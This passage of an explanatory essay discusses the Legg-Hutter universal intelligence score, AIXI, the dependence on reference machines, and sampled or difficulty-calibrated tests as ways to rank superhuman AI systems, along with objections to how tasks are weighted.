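There are infinitely many environments, so the weights can't all be equal. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

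*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a short list of tasks. The invented example below does the same, although real environments would need programs much longer than three bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Best human's reward | System A's reward | System B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
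| Maze | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Strategy game | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| **Score** | | | **0.60** | **0.72** | **0.74** |

System A's score, for example, is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.125 × 0.96 = 0.72. Both systems outperform the best human in every environment, so both are at the 100th percentile, but their scores differ. If full reward is possible in every environment, the highest possible score is 0.875. In that case, System A has closed 44 percent of the gap between the best human's score and that maximum, and System B has closed 51 percent.

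Breadth also raises a system's score. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue's score to be very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward, and mostly repeats them, would score higher.

### AIXI, the highest-scoring agent

In the full version of the test, nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Two environments can look identical at the start and reward opposite first moves, so no agent can do as well as possible in both. The agent that makes the best compromise is AIXI, which Hutter defined. It works in three steps:

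1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, and gives each one the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)).
2. After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the others.
3. It considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the weighted hypotheses.

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI, unlike Google's self-driving software, starts with no knowledge of roads. Genewein and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair unless AIXI first learns from the same training data. They accept that, even then, a more specialised system may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage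 becomes certain only as the range of tasks grows very broad.

Genewein and colleagues call this limit Universal AI and put it beyond ASI, at the end of their continuum of intelligence. They use it to make some claims about all possible systems, such as that no system can learn from data more efficiently than Universal AI on average.

No computer can run AIXI. Researchers have designed algorithms that approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of it to keep improving steadily. Real systems also face physical limits, such as the speed of light and the energy that computation requires, so their best possible performance is below AIXI's. Arbital points out that a supernova's heat is also limited, yet it would still burn someone in a flame-retardant suit. The best performance of real systems could likewise be very high.

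### A maximum that no program reaches

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every agent's score is above 0 and below 1. No computer program can equal AIXI's score, which is the maximum, but programs can get arbitrarily close to it, so for any program there is another with a higher score. The scale can therefore separate any number of superhuman systems, which a percentile can't do.

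The proof uses a program that looks up AIXI's first moves in a table. If each reward counts 5 percent less than the one before it, the rewards after the first 90 steps make up less than 1 percent of the total, so a program that copied AIXI for 90 steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI. If the environment had only two possible responses at each step, the table would need more than 10²⁷ entries.

Legg and Hutter would count even such a table as highly intelligent, because they judge agents only by results. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that their measure ignores the agent's own computation, so two systems could have the same score even if one needed a second for each decision and the other a century. Legg and Hutter argue that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. A rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its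 brain was smaller. That may be right about the word "intelligence", but anyone deciding how to supervise a superhuman system would need to know its speed as well as its score.

A more serious problem for dividing the superhuman tier is that nobody knows where people fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments but find it hard to predict how they would do in complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing what people see, hear and feel, so they suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. Without a score for the best human, an evaluator can't tell where the superhuman part of the scale begins.

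### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of that program to *K*. But even a 20-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

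In the toy example, suppose a different machine describes the strategy game in one bit and the repeating pattern in three. System A's score rises to 0.765 and System B's falls to 0.56, so their order reverses even though neither system has changed.

Leike and Hutter show how much the Legg-Hutter score can depend on the choice of machine. They construct a machine that gives 99.9 percent of the weight to a single environment, in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other leads to none. Every agent then scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001, depending on its first move. With a suitable machine, a program that does nothing can get almost the highest possible score. Another machine can reduce the score of an AIXI built for a different machine almost to zero. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Their criticism is hard to attribute to misunderstanding,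 because Hutter helped devise the score.

The best reply is that such machines are highly artificial. Legg and Hutter suggested using only simple reference machines, and expected switching between them to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) add that very powerful agents such as AIXI should score well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments first. They accept that the choice of machine matters for weaker agents. Leike and Hutter considered allowing only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

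AIXI can also perform badly because of its starting assumptions. If they imply that any unfamiliar action will end in disaster, it may never try one and so never correct the error. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making the agent explore more, for example by Thompson sampling (acting on a hypothesis picked at random according to its probability), can reduce this problem. More exploration doesn't settle, however, which reference machine an evaluator should use for scoring. Different simple machines would probably all rank a vastly superhuman system above a slightly superhuman one, but they could easily rank two systems as close as A and B differently.

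### Tests that a computer can run

Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness estimated it by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, used each program as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. Shorter programs come up more often, so the sample gives simple environments more weight. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps before responding.

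This method is poorly suited to separating superhuman systems from one another, because such a test would need long, difficult problems and the method would almost never produce them. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of appearing, so a program that is 30 bits longer appears about a billion times less often. Legg and Veness's simple machine is also biased towards small mathematical and logical problems like those in IQ tests.

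In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) deliberately constructs difficult problems. Each is a sequence to continue, such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, where the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, given the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. The reference machine is a small language model, so rules based on common knowledge have short descriptions. Hernández-Orallo also rejects ambiguous sequences such as a, b, b, c, c, where the next letter could be c (one a, two b's, three c's) or d (one a, then two of each letter).

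Because the test's designer starts with the rule, the test can include questions of known difficulty that no person or AI system can yet answer. This is an advantage over unsolved mathematical problems, whose difficulty nobody knows in advance. Twelve language models took the first version, and their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Their ability scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the strongest model, the verified questions beyond its ability covered a range of about 190 bits, where each ten extra bits correspond to about a thousand times as much searching.

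The calculated difficulty is only an upper bound, because a clever system might find a shorter route to the answer. The ability scale runs from zero to infinity, so, like the scales based on item response theory, it measures distance rather than closeness to a limit. The test also covers only one kind of problem. Legg and Hutter criticised its 1998 predecessor, the C-test, because test-takers only had to recognise patterns and never had to act. Still, this test is the most promising of those derived from the theory for measuring superhuman systems. Only language models took the first version, so placing the best human on its scale would be a useful next step.

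### Which tasks should count?

Even if researchers agree on a reference machine, simplicity may be the wrong basis for weighting environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points to another assumption behind the score, that performance across all environments is comparable enough to combine into a single number.

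The weights can also make an enormous practical improvement barely change the score. Suppose the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long. A system that went from losing every game to playing perfectly would raise its score by less than 10⁻³⁰¹. If designing medicines were equally complex, learning to cure a major disease would add no more than that. A logarithmic scale could magnify small differences near the maximum, but an evaluator would first have to know the maximum, and the weights would still not reflect what people value.

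Genewein and colleagues suggest that evaluators could limit the score to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about Universal AI, so a milder option is to give the interesting tasks more weight. Both options require someone to decide which tasks are interesting.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no measure of generality can avoid this decision, because a claim that a system is general has no definite meaning until someone specifies a task distribution (a set of tasks and how much each one counts). Majumdar makes the same objection to "human-level" intelligence. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, so there is no standard human to compare with. Their abilities also suit a narrow range of tasks. They fail at large calculations that are trivial for a computer, but easily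 understand what a speaker implies because they have grown up among other speakers. Majumdar therefore considers "human-level" a sociological comparison and not a definition of general ability.

This objection is much stronger against general ratings than against ratings for single tasks. "Better than every chess player" specifies both the task and the people, but "superhuman at most cognitive tasks" doesn't specify the tasks, so the same system can fall at several levels of the 2023 framework. The Legg-Hutter score meets Majumdar's demand, because every environment has a definite weight once someone has chosen the reference machine.

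Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make a system lose its AGI status, if it gives more weight to tasks that the system fails. This is more of a problem for labels than for scores. Suppose a label requires an average of 0.90 on tasks marked from 0 to 1, and a system averages 0.905. If 1 percent of the weight moves to tasks on which the system scores zero, its average falls to about 0.896. The system loses the label even though its average has fallen by less than 0.01.
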